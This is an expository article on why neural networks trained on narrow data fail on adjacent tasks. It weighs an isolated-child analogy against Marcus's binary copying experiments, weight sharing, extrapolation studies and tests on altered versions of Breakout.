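# Why neural networks trained on narrow data fail on adjacent tasks, and how far the comparison with an isolated child holds

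## The comparison with an isolated child, and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its answers come close to the right ones. These networks can recognise objects in photographs, play video games and write text. But a network that does one task well may do badly on another that looks almost the same to a person. Researchers discuss this well-known weakness as a problem of generalisation, which is how far a learner's performance carries over from its training examples to other cases.

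One explanation comes from a thought experiment about a child who grows up alone in a closed room, where the only thing to do is hit a target with a stick as it crosses the floor. After some years the child hits it nearly every time, but when taken to a baseball field and handed a bat, the child is hopeless. An observer would probably blame the child's upbringing rather than the child's brain. If the comparison holds, what looks like a defect in a neural network is a defect in its training data.

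In this comparison, the newborn child stands for the untrained network, and the isolation stands for the training set, the collection of examples the network learns from. Narrow data are examples that vary in few of the ways the world varies. The moving target stands for the trained task, and baseball stands for an adjacent task, meaning one that people regard as close to the trained task because it uses many of the same skills.

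The comparison is weakest between the newborn and the untrained network. Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that the brain begins as a general learning mechanism with a reward system, a rough initial architecture and a small library of innate circuits, and learns everything else. An "infant" machine like this would be mostly random noise inside, as a network is before training. If Cannell is right, the comparison is fair. But commenters objected that a newborn horse walks and runs within hours, and that human newborns can already pick out faces. One reply attributed the horse's early abilities to motor circuits in the brainstem, which Cannell allows for. How much is innate in a newborn is disputed, but an untrained network has none of it unless its designers build it in.

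The isolated child also has more varied experience than the word "isolated" suggests. Even in the closed room, it sees its own hands, drops the stick and watches it fall, and bumps into walls, whereas a network trained on a file of target positions receives only those positions.

### Older relatives of the comparison

The idea that a machine needs an upbringing dates from the first years of computing. In *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing (1948) suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganised machine", and held that human intelligence reaches its potential only with suitable education. He also described how one might educate simple machines by reward and punishment. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, he wrote two years later that he had taught "a few things" to a "child-machine" of his own.

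A closer comparison appears in the comments under Cannell's essay. It concerns parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones (1011 contains three, so its parity is odd). One commenter complained that no machine learning system had learned such functions efficiently, although any person of average intelligence could learn parity from a few examples. The reply was that such a person already has parity on a mental list of perhaps a thousand kinds of function worth trying. A network that starts from scratch has no such list, so learning parity from raw data amounts to inventing it. The fair human comparison would be a person raised from infancy without mathematics or anything related, then given the same raw strings.

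The objection was raised again with a different example, in which a Neolithic person is shown a row of black and white pebbles and rewarded for adding whichever pebble makes the number of black ones even. The argument was that somebody who can build traps and plan a hunt would surely think of going along the row and flipping a mental switch at each black pebble. The reply was that they might, but that laying the pebbles out in a row already simplifies the problem, because someone who takes them one at a time only has to combine the parity so far with one more pebble. Another participant then got a small recurrent network, which takes its input item by item, to learn parity in a few minutes on a laptop, after some trial and error with the settings.

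Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment on people, so both sides' claims about people rest on intuition. The Neolithic hunter is a poor stand-in for the isolated child, because the hunter lacks arithmetic but has otherwise had a full life, with tools, quarrels, journeys and years of seeing cause and effect. Growing up without one subject is a much milder deprivation than growing up with only one activity. A person might well recover from the milder one, but that wouldn't make the harsher one any less crippling. The laptop experiment is more informative because it changed the learner and the form of the input but kept the upbringing just as limited.

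### How training works

The internal numbers of a network are its weights. In the most common kind of training, the computer takes an example, compares the network's answer with the right one, and works out the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Machine learning, according to *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), has largely consisted of variations on this one principle: pick a simple quantity such as classification error, and make it small. The usual method is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then it moves all the weights a little way downhill:

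$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

$w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the step size.

A machine with a single weight can show the process. Suppose it must time a swing at an approaching ball, and it predicts that the ball will arrive after $w \times d$ seconds, where $d$ is the distance in metres. A ball that starts 20 metres away and flies at 10 metres per second arrives after 2 seconds. With $w = 0$, the prediction is 0 seconds and the squared error is 4. The slope of the loss is −80, so a step size of 0.001 raises the weight to 0.08, which changes the prediction to 1.6 seconds and reduces the loss to 0.16. Another step raises the weight to 0.096 and reduces the loss to 0.0064. The weight is approaching 0.1, which is correct for every distance, but only if the ball flies at 10 metres per second.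 The weight now depends on the speed of the training balls, but as long as they all have that speed, the loss goes to zero and nothing seems wrong.

### New samples, new distributions, new tasks

The training distribution, $P$, is the range of examples, with their frequencies, from which the training data come. Write $f$ for the trained network and $\ell$ for the loss on one example with input $x$ and right answer $y$. The average error under $P$ is then

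$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

and the average error under some other distribution $Q$, say the pitches in a real game, is $R_Q(f)$, with $Q$ in place of $P$. If $\hat{L}(f)$ is the average loss on the training examples themselves, the error under $Q$ splits up as follows:

$$R_Q(f) = \hat{L}(f) + \big[R_P(f) - \hat{L}(f)\big] + \big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the added error on new samples from the same source. It is large when a network has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental features of its training examples. The second bracket is the added error from moving to a new distribution. More data from $P$ will usually shrink the first bracket but may not shrink the second, just as another ten years in the closed room would not prepare the child for a pitcher.

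Rohlfs's (2022) survey, *Generalization in neural networks*, sorts generalisation into six levels, three of which matter most here. New samples come from the same population as the training data. New distributions contain out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, which were rare or absent in training. One example is a lion on a city block, which people name at once but some popular image classifiers get wrong. New tasks require different kinds of answer, and a network can't make predictions for them until somebody reconfigures it, because it has no output that corresponds to the new answers. Rohlfs warns that authors use these terms in overlapping ways, and the categories also blur in practice. His evidence on popular image classifiers suggests that overfitting consistently accounts for errors on 20% or more of test cases. However, the test images came from a separately compiled collection, so some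 of those errors may be due to a change in distribution instead.

An experiment on judging whether two shapes are the same shows why the brackets should be kept separate. Nautilus reported in *Same or Different* that Ricci's research group trained an image-recognition network on many pairs of shapes. The network was right up to 75% of the time on new pairs from the same image set, but its accuracy fell steadily when the researchers made the shapes larger or moved them farther apart. In 2020 Christina Funke and Judy Borowski of the University of Tübingen raised accuracy on the original image set above 90% by using a network with 50 layers instead of six. They did not test the deeper network on images from outside the set, so their result provides information about $R_P$ but not $R_Q$.

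"Bias" also has two senses here. Training bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the situations in which people use the learner. For instance, The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* explains that photographs in a dataset show an object in only a few settings, and that a network trained on them relies on those settings. Inductive bias is the learner's built-in tendency to favor some of the rules that fit the data over others. Every learner needs such a tendency because a finite set of examples always fits many rules.

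The swing-timing machine illustrates both. Suppose it receives the ball's speed $v$ as a second input, and every training ball travels at 10 metres per second. The rules "distance divided by speed" and "a tenth of a second per metre" then both have zero error under $P$. Let $Q$ consist of throws from 20 metres, half at 10 metres per second and half at 20. The first rule still makes no errors. The second is correct for the slow balls but predicts 2 seconds for the fast ones, which arrive after 1, so its average squared error is 0.5. The constant speed is the training bias, and it makes distance alone a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. Whether the machine learns the shortcut depends on its inductive bias, because both rules fit the training data equally well.

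If the training distances run from 10 to 30 metres, a throw from 17 metres requires interpolation, because it falls within the range of the examples, while a throw from 50 metres requires extrapolation, because it falls outside that range. At the old speed, both rules give the right answer at 50 metres. So a learner can succeed outside the range of its data, depending on which rule it has learned.

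### Missing information and failed reuse

On the baseball field, the child often swings late because the pitch is faster than the target ever was. When it does hit the ball, it stands still because nobody has told it to run to first base.

The child stands still because it lacks information. Suppose that people outside the room play either baseball or cricket, and that the child's life in the room is the same either way. A batter who hits a fair ball has to run in baseball but not in cricket, and nothing the child has experienced can help it work out which rule applies. If the two games are equally likely, the child will be right half the time, however intelligent it is. A network that has never received the rules of a game is in the same position, so we can't tell from its failure how well it can learn.

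A child who swings late at a fast pitch has failed to reuse skills it already has. It can track a moving object and time a hit, and a faster throw or a heavier bat only requires adjusting those skills. The child's experience doesn't strictly determine the right timing either, since a fixed delay per metre fits everything that happened in the room. But a learner with quite general tendencies, such as using the speeds it can see, would get the fast pitch roughly right, whereas no general tendency would give it the rules of baseball. The boundary between failing to reuse a skill and lacking the necessary information depends on which tendencies count as general, so it will be fuzzy in places.

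Zero-shot transfer, which is performance on a new task with no further training on it, cannot separate the two failures when the new task has new rules. It is more informative to teach the rules and then compare how many examples the learner needs with how many a learner starting from nothing needs. If the child needs fewer lessons than a beginner, the child has reused something from the years with the target.

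### Three places to put the blame

When a network fails to reuse what it has learned, its training data may have been too poor. This is the explanation suggested by the comparison with an isolated child, and Lampinen's *Flexibility in Neural Network Models* defends a version of it, tracing the inflexibility of networks to the simplistic way people often train them. If this explanation is right, the same network will stop failing when trained on more varied data.

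Another possibility is that the learner is deficient, as the psychologist Gary Marcus has argued of standard networks since the 1990s. If so, some failures should persist after training on better data, or a different learner should succeed on the same narrow data where the network fails. An animal that generalised well after an equally barren upbringing would be strong evidence that the network is deficient.

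Or the test may compare unlike learners, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued about contests between people and machines. A reply under Cannell's essay points out that people who pick up an Atari game for the first time already have trained vision and motor systems, and that its designers made the game for those systems. If this explains the gap, much of it should close once both learners have had the same experience and take the same test.

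The explanations can all be partly true of a single failure. The isolated-child comparison rests on a guess that the child would keep swinging late, which is much less obvious than its not knowing the rules. If the child adjusted after a handful of throws, while a network with equally narrow experience needed thousands, the comparison would count against the network, because their experience would not explain the difference.

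## A network that has only seen even numbers

An even number written in binary ends in 0, and an odd number ends in 1. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, used this to build a task small enough to follow every weight. He listed even five-digit binary numbers, each paired with itself: 00010 with 00010, 00110 with 00110, and so on up to 11110. When he asked adults what should go with 11111, they consistently answered 11111, though he describes this testing as informal and gives no figures.

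Marcus's networks, trained on the even numbers in a ten-digit version of the task, answered differently. Given an odd number, they copied the first nine digits and put a 0 at the end. They kept failing when he varied the learning rate, the order of the examples, and the number of hidden units and layers (hidden units sit between the input and the output). Yet a network of the same kind could learn to copy, since it easily mastered all 1,024 numbers when the training set included the odd ones.

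### Why the last output stays at 0

The failure is easiest to derive for a network with five inputs, five outputs and nothing in between. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th digit of the input, output $j$ is

$$a_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from digit $i$ to output $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant that training also adjusts. Engineers call this constant a bias, but we call it an offset because it is unrelated to training bias or inductive bias. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and an output above 0.5 counts as a 1.

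Write $t_j$ for the right value of output $j$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outputs, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = (a_j - t_j)\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = a_j - t_j$$

The slope for a weight is the output's error multiplied by the input. Marcus's equations include another factor, $a_j(1-a_j)$, because his networks minimised squared error. This factor changes the size of the steps but doesn't affect the argument.

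The last digit is 0 in every training example, so $x_5 = 0$ and the slope for every weight leading out of the last input is zero. Those weights keep their random starting values however long training goes on. The correct value of the last output is also always 0, so the slope for its offset is $a_5$, which is positive, and every step of gradient descent lowers the offset.

Suppose the offset has fallen to −5, the weight from the last input to the last output is still its starting value of 0.1, and the other four weights into this output are zero. For an even number the last output is $\sigma(-5)$, about 0.0067, and for an odd number it is $\sigma(-4.9)$, about 0.0074. Both count as 0. (In practice training would push the other four weights below zero, which makes the output smaller still.) An odd number would produce a 1 only if the weight from the last input exceeded 5, and training never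 changes that weight.

The network can learn to copy the first digit because that digit is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. Training might bring the digit's weight to 10 and its offset to −5, which gives an output of 0.993 for a 1 and 0.007 for a 0. Manually setting the idle weight to 10 as well would make the network copy odd numbers correctly. Its outputs on even numbers, and therefore its training loss, would not change, because both 10 and 0.1 give zero when multiplied by zero.

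Hidden layers don't help, for two reasons that Marcus groups under the name "training independence". The weights leading out of an input that is always 0 never change, whatever happens at the other inputs. The weights leading into an output change according to that output's own error, so training four outputs to copy their inputs doesn't train the fifth to do the same. The outputs share the hidden units, but the weights from those units to each output still have to be trained separately.

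### One set of examples, many rules

Of the 32 five-digit binary numbers, the training examples cover only the 16 even ones. For each of the 16 odd numbers, the last output digit could be 0 or 1 without contradicting any example, so $2^{16}$, or 65,536, rules for that digit fit the data. One rule is to copy the last digit. Another is to always output 0, which copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers.

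In a later chapter, *Relations between Variables*, Marcus insists that there is "no flaw in the training algorithm itself". A final 1 never occurred in training, so its probability based on the examples is zero. People and networks arrive at different rules from the same examples because their inductive biases differ. Part of the network's bias comes from its initial weights, which are small and random. An input that never varied in training keeps its initial weight, so it has almost no effect when it does vary.

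The same thing happens with curves. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) imagine noisy points scattered around a parabola, $y = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2$, over a short stretch of the $x$-axis. They call that stretch the interpolation zone, the region the training examples span. A flexible network can fit the points there about as well as the true parabola does. Only a learner that has found the formula will predict the curve correctly outside the zone.

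They tested this with a sine wave. Their network had three hidden layers of 300 units each and about 180,600 weights, and it trained on 10,000 points with $x$ between −5 and 5. Its predictions lay on the curve for new points in that range, but not for points between 5 and 15 on either side of zero, where the wave continues in the same pattern. A second network, which predicted how a wave would continue over time, trained on frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It predicted accurately at frequencies of 3 and 4, which the training set had left out, but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

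In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied what networks built from ReLU units predict outside their training data. A ReLU, a very common type of unit, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network's predictions soon follow a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the pattern also appeared in their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Just beyond the training data, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

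A ReLU network trained on a piece of a parabola will diverge from the parabola soon after the training data end. Say the curve is $y = x^2$, the examples run from −2 to 2, and the network continues past $x = 2$ in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 4. At $x = 4$ it predicts 12 instead of 16, and at $x = 10$ it predicts 36 instead of 100.

How a network extrapolates depends heavily on how it is built. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a unit that squares its input, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function well. A four-layer network of the same units did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. Outside the training data, each network continued the kind of curve its units tend to produce, and it did well when the target function followed the same kind of curve.

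But the training data also matter, even when the true rule is a straight line and so suits a ReLU network. Xu and colleagues found that such networks extrapolated linear rules accurately if the training examples lay in all directions from the origin. The errors were much larger if one input stayed constant throughout training, as the last digit does in Marcus's task and as the ball's speed did for the swing-timing machine. The spread of the examples matters more than their number. In the idealised case, four examples, one in each direction along each axis, are enough to learn a linear rule with two inputs, whereas a million examples with one input fixed may not be enough.

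### Widening the zone

Hasson and colleagues conclude that if networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, they should be trained on so much of the world that little is left to extrapolate to. This conclusion favours the isolated-child comparison. They extended the sine-wave data to run from −15 to 15, but made the curve an arbitrary random walk outside the original range. After retraining on 30,000 points, the same network predicted new points accurately across the whole extended range. A learner that had inferred the sine rule from the middle section and applied it further out would have been badly wrong. Extrapolating from a simple rule works only if the rule still holds, and something as complicated as human faces may have no simple rule to find.

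Hasson and colleagues use faces as their main example. FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015, was trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. They report that it reached 95–99% accuracy on common benchmarks and also worked on people it had not seen in training. They say the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones, as people do with faces of a kind they rarely meet. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also predict that a network trained on about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, would perform more like a human.

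FaceNet's success is good evidence that wide data can make weak extrapolation harmless, but it is not evidence that people recognise faces or copy digits in the same way. The adults in Marcus's test saw a list of examples with the same gap as the network's, and they still applied the pattern correctly to the missing numbers.

### What Marcus concluded

Marcus was arguing against eliminative connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain the mind without symbols or variables. A variable here is a placeholder, like the $x$ in "for any $x$, the output is $x$". A learner that has this rule can apply it to values of $x$ it has never seen as well as to familiar ones.

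His reasoning depends on what he calls the training space. An input lies inside it if every one of its features has occurred somewhere in the training examples, even if the combination is new. The number 11111 lies outside because no example had a 1 in the last place. He argues that people can extend some rules to items outside this space. They can complete "a blicket is a ..." after hearing "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", even though they have never heard the word "blicket" before. Standard networks cannot do this, so he concludes that people must be doing something else, using innate machinery for manipulating symbols.

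He and his colleagues also offered evidence from infants. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-word "sentences" that followed a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then heard sentences made entirely of new words, and paid attention longer when the pattern was broken.

Marcus tried to answer the objection that people have had much broader experience than his networks. He first trained a network to copy all ten-digit numbers, including odd ones, so that it had plenty of experience with a final 1. Then he trained it to reverse the digits, using only even numbers, and it failed to reverse odd ones. The weights from the last input had changed during the first task, but during the second they stayed at values that suited copying. By contrast, anyone who sees W X H become H X W will turn S O C into C O S. Marcus concluded that people differ from the networks in the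 computations they perform, not in their experience.

The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because one extra task on the same ten digits is a very small addition to an upbringing. It does show that familiarity with an input is not enough for this kind of network, which seriously weakens the idea that a little more exposure would fix the failure.

Marcus allowed that motor control and skill learning might not depend on symbols and might work much as these networks do. The later chapter describes some experimental evidence for this. Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan had people point at targets with a computer mouse and secretly altered the feedback at one or two places. People adjusted their pointing at those places, but the adjustment shrank quickly with distance from them. Hitting a ball is a motor skill, so even on Marcus's view the isolated child might well keep swinging late.

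### Two replies from the network side

Jeff Elman, who had built some of the networks that Marcus criticised, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He separates two meanings of "outside the training space". A learner may meet a familiar item in an unfamiliar role, or a feature that it has never perceived. Elman thinks only failures with familiar items would be worrying, and that Marcus's examples concern unfamiliar features.

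He points out that animals also fail with unfamiliar features. In 1970, Blakemore and Cooper found that kittens that saw no horizontal stripes early in life failed to develop the neurons that respond to them. Infants seem to be sensitive to the speech sounds of all human languages, but later distinguish only those they hear around them. An infant in a laboratory has also heard speech at home, so syllables that are new in the experiment may consist of familiar sounds. This is another form of the isolated-child comparison, in which the network fails because it has had no experience outside the experiment.

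Elman showed that networks can succeed with familiar items in unfamiliar roles. He trained a network to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language, in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. Early in training, the network assigned "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training trials, it predicted "boy" as an acceptable word there. "Boy" had occurred in many of the same places as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", such as the subject of "eat", so the network's hidden units responded to all these words in similar ways, and what it had learned about the others also applied to "boy".

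Marcus answered that this was an easier kind of generalisation, inside the training space. Elman's task only requires the network to put a new case into a category it already has, whereas copying requires a different output for each new input, which the network can't work out from similarity to old inputs. He seems to be right about that. The kittens are also a weaker parallel than they first appear, because his digit-reversing network had used the last input extensively and still failed. But Elman's point about infants still holds, since nobody knows how much of their success comes from seven months of listening.

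In 1999, James McClelland and David Plaut criticised the conclusions Marcus drew from the infants. But *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) reports that they agreed a network generalises only if old and new cases produce overlapping patterns of activity somewhere inside it. Two inputs may have nothing in common at the surface and still activate the same hidden units, as "boy" and "girl" did for Elman, and then learning about one carries over to the other. In the even-numbers network, the weights from the last input are still random, so nothing makes a final 1 activate the hidden units in the way that other 1s do. Either other experience or the network's design has to create the overlap.

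### The same sixteen numbers with shared weights

Mitchell and Bowers changed the design. They trained two single-layer networks on the 16 even five-digit binary numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones. One network was fully connected, with a separate weight from every input to every output. The other was convolutional, so it applied the same small set of weights at every position. Engineers developed this arrangement for images, so that a network trained to detect a dog in one corner can also detect it in another.

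| Network | Even numbers (training) | Odd numbers (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 100% | 12% |
| Shared weights | 100% | 100% |

The figures are averages over 100 runs, each with different random starting weights. The 12% is probably due to luck, since the idle weight sometimes starts out large enough to produce the correct output.

In the simplest version of weight sharing, a single weight $w$ connects each digit to the output in the same place, and the slope of the loss adds up the contributions from all five places:

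$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{j=1}^{5}(a_j - t_j)\,x_j$$

The last place still contributes nothing to changes in $w$, because $x_5$ is still 0, but it uses the same $w$ that the other four places change. If training brings $w$ to 10 with a shared offset of −5, the last place outputs $\sigma(5)$, or 0.993, the first time the network receives a final 1.

Weight sharing restricts what a network can compute. The fully connected network can compute everything the convolutional one can, and much more. The convolutional network succeeds because, at least in this simplest version, it cannot represent "copy the first four digits and end with 0", so it cannot learn that rule.

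Mitchell and Bowers repeated the comparison with the patterns from the infant study, sharing weights across words instead of positions. On sequences of new words, the network with shared weights was right every time, and the network without them scored 45%, about chance. The test used only four sequences, so the result is better evidence that the method works than of how well it works.

Marcus anticipated this sort of solution in 1998, when he considered a device that moves along the string and passes one digit at a time through a single connection. He agreed that it would copy anything, but regarded it as a symbolic program ("repeat for each digit: copy it") built from network parts. He might say the same of weight sharing. Mitchell and Bowers themselves describe variables and shared weights as two ways to meet the same requirement, that a rule should apply to whatever item fills the slot.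 It is therefore still debatable whether the result counts for or against symbols in the mind.

The cause of the failure is much clearer here. Both networks were trained on the same 16 examples, and the one with weight sharing got every odd number right, so the data alone can't explain the failure. They are still part of the explanation, because they left the last digit undetermined, and adding some odd numbers to the training set would have fixed the fully connected network too. Weight sharing helps only because the designers guessed correctly that all positions follow the same rule. If the intended rule had been "round down to the nearest even number", the training examples would have been identical, and the fully connected network would have been the one that generalised correctly.

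The comparison with people may also be less fair than it looks. A person sees that the same two symbols recur in every position and that the output lines up with the input. In a fully connected network, the fifth input is no more closely linked to the fifth output than to the second. Mitchell and Bowers suggest imagining the human equivalent, in which every position has its own arbitrary pair of symbols and the output comes back in a scrambled order. People would find it much harder to guess what an unseen symbol should become. Nobody has reported running that version, but it would be closer to the network's task.

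This leaves the origin of the human preference for copying unexplained. Adults who answer 11111 may have been born with a tendency to treat all positions alike, or may have learned it from years of reading and counting. Experiments on infants can't settle the question, because even a seven-month-old has heard too much speech. Settling it would require a learner whose whole upbringing the experimenter controls.

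## Game-playing networks when Breakout is slightly changed

In Breakout, an Atari game from the 1970s, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. A network trained only on Breakout is the closest machine counterpart to the child who has only hit a moving target. It is also easy to test, because researchers can change one feature of the game, leave the rest alone, and see how the score changes.

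Programs usually learn such games by reinforcement learning. The program, or agent, chooses actions and receives a reward (here, the points), but nobody supplies the right move for each situation. A typical agent takes in the last four frames of the screen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so that its input shows which way the ball is moving. Its network turns these frames into a probability for each move of the joystick. At first the moves are random. The computer then compares the points that follow a move with the points the network had predicted, and adjusts the weights. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

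$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, A\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability of move $a$ on screen $s$, and $A$ is the points scored minus the points predicted. Training makes the move more likely on similar screens if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative. The agent has no other training signal, so training shapes what it represents about balls and paddles only through the effect on the score.

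### Five altered versions of the game

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested an agent of this kind, A3C, on altered versions of Breakout. The agent had trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game and received no further training. One version raised the paddle by a few pixels. Another put a wall in the middle of the screen, so the agent had to aim around it. A third had a block of bricks that reappeared somewhere else whenever the ball hit it, and a fourth had no bricks but three balls to keep in the air.

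The fifth test needed separate training, in which hitting a brick of any of six colours earned a point and hitting one of two other colours lost a point. The penalty bricks appeared in random places during training. In the test, they were all on one side and the point-earning bricks were all on the other, so an agent that had learned what the colours meant should have aimed for the point-earning side.

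The table gives average points per game. The last column is for the Schema Network, a system Kansky and colleagues developed at the company Vicarious AI.

| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Moving block | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling three balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |
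| Penalty bricks on one side | −3.80 | 1.55 | 5.77 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard game, so raising the paddle did it no harm. Because the paper gives no score for A3C on the standard game, we can't tell how much of its skill A3C lost. With the raised paddle and the image alone, A3C averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 20 points, so some games must have gone quite well. However, the first four A3C averages come from the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network's come from all five.

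Kansky and colleagues also tested Progressive Networks, which are designed for transfer. For each new task, they freeze the old network and connect a new copy of A3C to it. The new copy must train on the new task, so there is no zero-shot score. After 100,000 frames of the standard game, the system still needed much of another 45,000 frames to learn the middle-wall version. The Schema Network played that version well from the start and learned nothing more from the extra frames.

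### Same information, different learner

A Schema Network needs a vision system to give it a list of objects and their properties, so comparing it with an A3C agent that had only the picture would be unfair. Kansky and colleagues therefore gave a second A3C agent, and the Progressive Networks, 34 extra image layers. Four marked what kind of object each pixel belonged to, and 30 marked the parts of the paddle. This gave the second A3C agent roughly the same information as the Schema Network. It did better than the image-only agent with the raised paddle and at juggling, but no better with the wall or the moving block, and it stayed far behind the Schema Network in all four games. Having to find the objects for itself was therefore not A3C's only problem.

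The two systems do very different things with the information. A schema is a local if-then rule, such as "a ball that is moving down and touching a piece of paddle will move up next". The learning program looks for a small set of rules that predicts what happens to each object in the next frame:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{D}\,\big|\,y - f_W(X)\,\big|_1 + C\,|W|_1$$

$X$ describes each object and its surroundings at one moment, $y$ records what happened next, and $D$ is the number of cases. $W$ lists the conditions in each rule, and $f_W$ is the resulting prediction. The first term counts wrong predictions. The second counts conditions, weighted by $C$, which penalizes long rules.

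Every rule the program learns is a template that applies to any object anywhere on the screen, the same device as the shared weights in Mitchell and Bowers's copying network. The rule it learned for a ball bouncing off the low paddle therefore still applies when the paddle is raised. To choose its moves, the program looks ahead for the soonest point it could score and works backwards to the actions that lead there. When the paddle is higher, the same search produces different moves.

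Kansky and colleagues built a good deal of knowledge about how games work into the Schema Network, including the assumption that causes are local and work the same way everywhere. Their versions of Breakout suited it, since nothing in them happened by chance and the program always received the objects without error. Training was also brief. The Schema Network had 100,000 frames of a miniature Breakout, and A3C had 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari agents receive. Newer agents trained on the full amount also fail after small changes, so A3C's limited training may not fully explain its failure.

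### Why a raised paddle leads to misses

Suppose the ball is at column $x$ and height $y$, and drifts $s$ columns to the right for every row it falls. If the paddle is at height $h$, the ball will reach it at column

$$x_{\text{land}} = x + s\,(y - h)$$

In standard Breakout, the paddle's height $h$ is fixed, say at 10. A ball falling from column 50 and height 40 that moves one column to the right per row will reach the paddle's height at column 80. If the paddle is raised to 15, the same ball reaches its height at column 75. An agent that still sends the paddle to column 80 is 5 columns off, and misses if the paddle reaches only 4 columns to either side of its centre.

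Training gives the good rule no advantage over the bad one, just as with the swing-timing machine and its constant ball speed. A network that reads the paddle's height from the screen makes the same moves in training as one with a height of 10 built into its weights, so $A$ is the same for both. Reading the height would take extra computation without raising the score in training.

The wrong height can't fully explain the failure, because a ball that falls straight down has $s = 0$ and lands in the same column whatever the height. An agent with the wrong height in its weights should still catch steep balls. But raising the paddle also makes the image unfamiliar. Image-based agents usually begin with convolutional layers, which respond to a paddle in any row. The layers after them have separate weights for each place on the screen, and the agent never trained with a paddle in the new row.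 When the paddle is there, the weights for that row affect the agent's move more or less arbitrarily, so it may miss even an easy ball. Kansky and colleagues infer from the scores that A3C had not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball.

If the paddle's height had varied in training, agents would have earned points by taking it into account, which is one reason some researchers train agents on many different levels. But the Schema Network coped with the change even though its paddle never changed height in training either, so the network's design also matters, as it did for the copying networks.

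### From Breakout to Pong

In Pong, the paddle moves up and down at the side of the screen, and the player has to return the ball to an opponent. The game uses many of the same skills as Breakout, but with the paddle's movement rotated by 90 degrees. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2019) report in *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer* that a deep network that has learned Pong takes longer to learn Breakout than an untrained network. They attribute this to deep networks learning a response to each arrangement of ball and paddle on the screen. A player who had memorised positions this way would struggle on a screen twice as tall, where keeping the paddle level with the ball could still work.

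Their own model, DORA, represents relations explicitly. To represent the ball being above the paddle, it uses some units for the ball, others for the paddle, and others for the roles "higher than something" and "lower than something". The units fire in sequence, with each role followed by the object that fills it: "higher", "ball", "lower", "paddle". If the paddle were above the ball, the same units would fire in a different order. A role therefore keeps its meaning whichever object fills it, much like the variables Marcus wanted.

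DORA learns these relations by comparing examples, finding what their features have in common, and forming units for the shared pattern. It then uses reinforcement learning to associate relations with moves. In Breakout, it might learn to move the paddle right when the ball is to the right of it.

*Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018), an earlier paper on the model, explains how DORA transfers what it learned in Breakout to Pong. During its first game of Pong, DORA describes the new screen with the relations it learned in Breakout. It matches moving the paddle up or down in Pong to moving it left or right in Breakout, and infers by analogy which relations call for which moves. The transfer also works from Pong to Breakout. A later paper, *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (2022), describes DORA as playing the second game without additional training.

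DORA is best understood as a proof of principle, as Doumas and colleagues present it. It succeeds because both games reward following the ball and because its designers gave it the means to compare positions and attach roles to objects. It would be no better than other systems at predicting a rule that only the new game has.

In another simulation, DORA learned relations from pictures of three-dimensional shapes instead of from a game, then used them to learn one video game and applied what it had learned to another. If people learn in a similar way, the isolated child is better prepared than the thought experiment suggests. Years with a stick and a target would be enough to learn "left of", "above" and "faster than", which also apply on a baseball field.

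### Later agents on easier games

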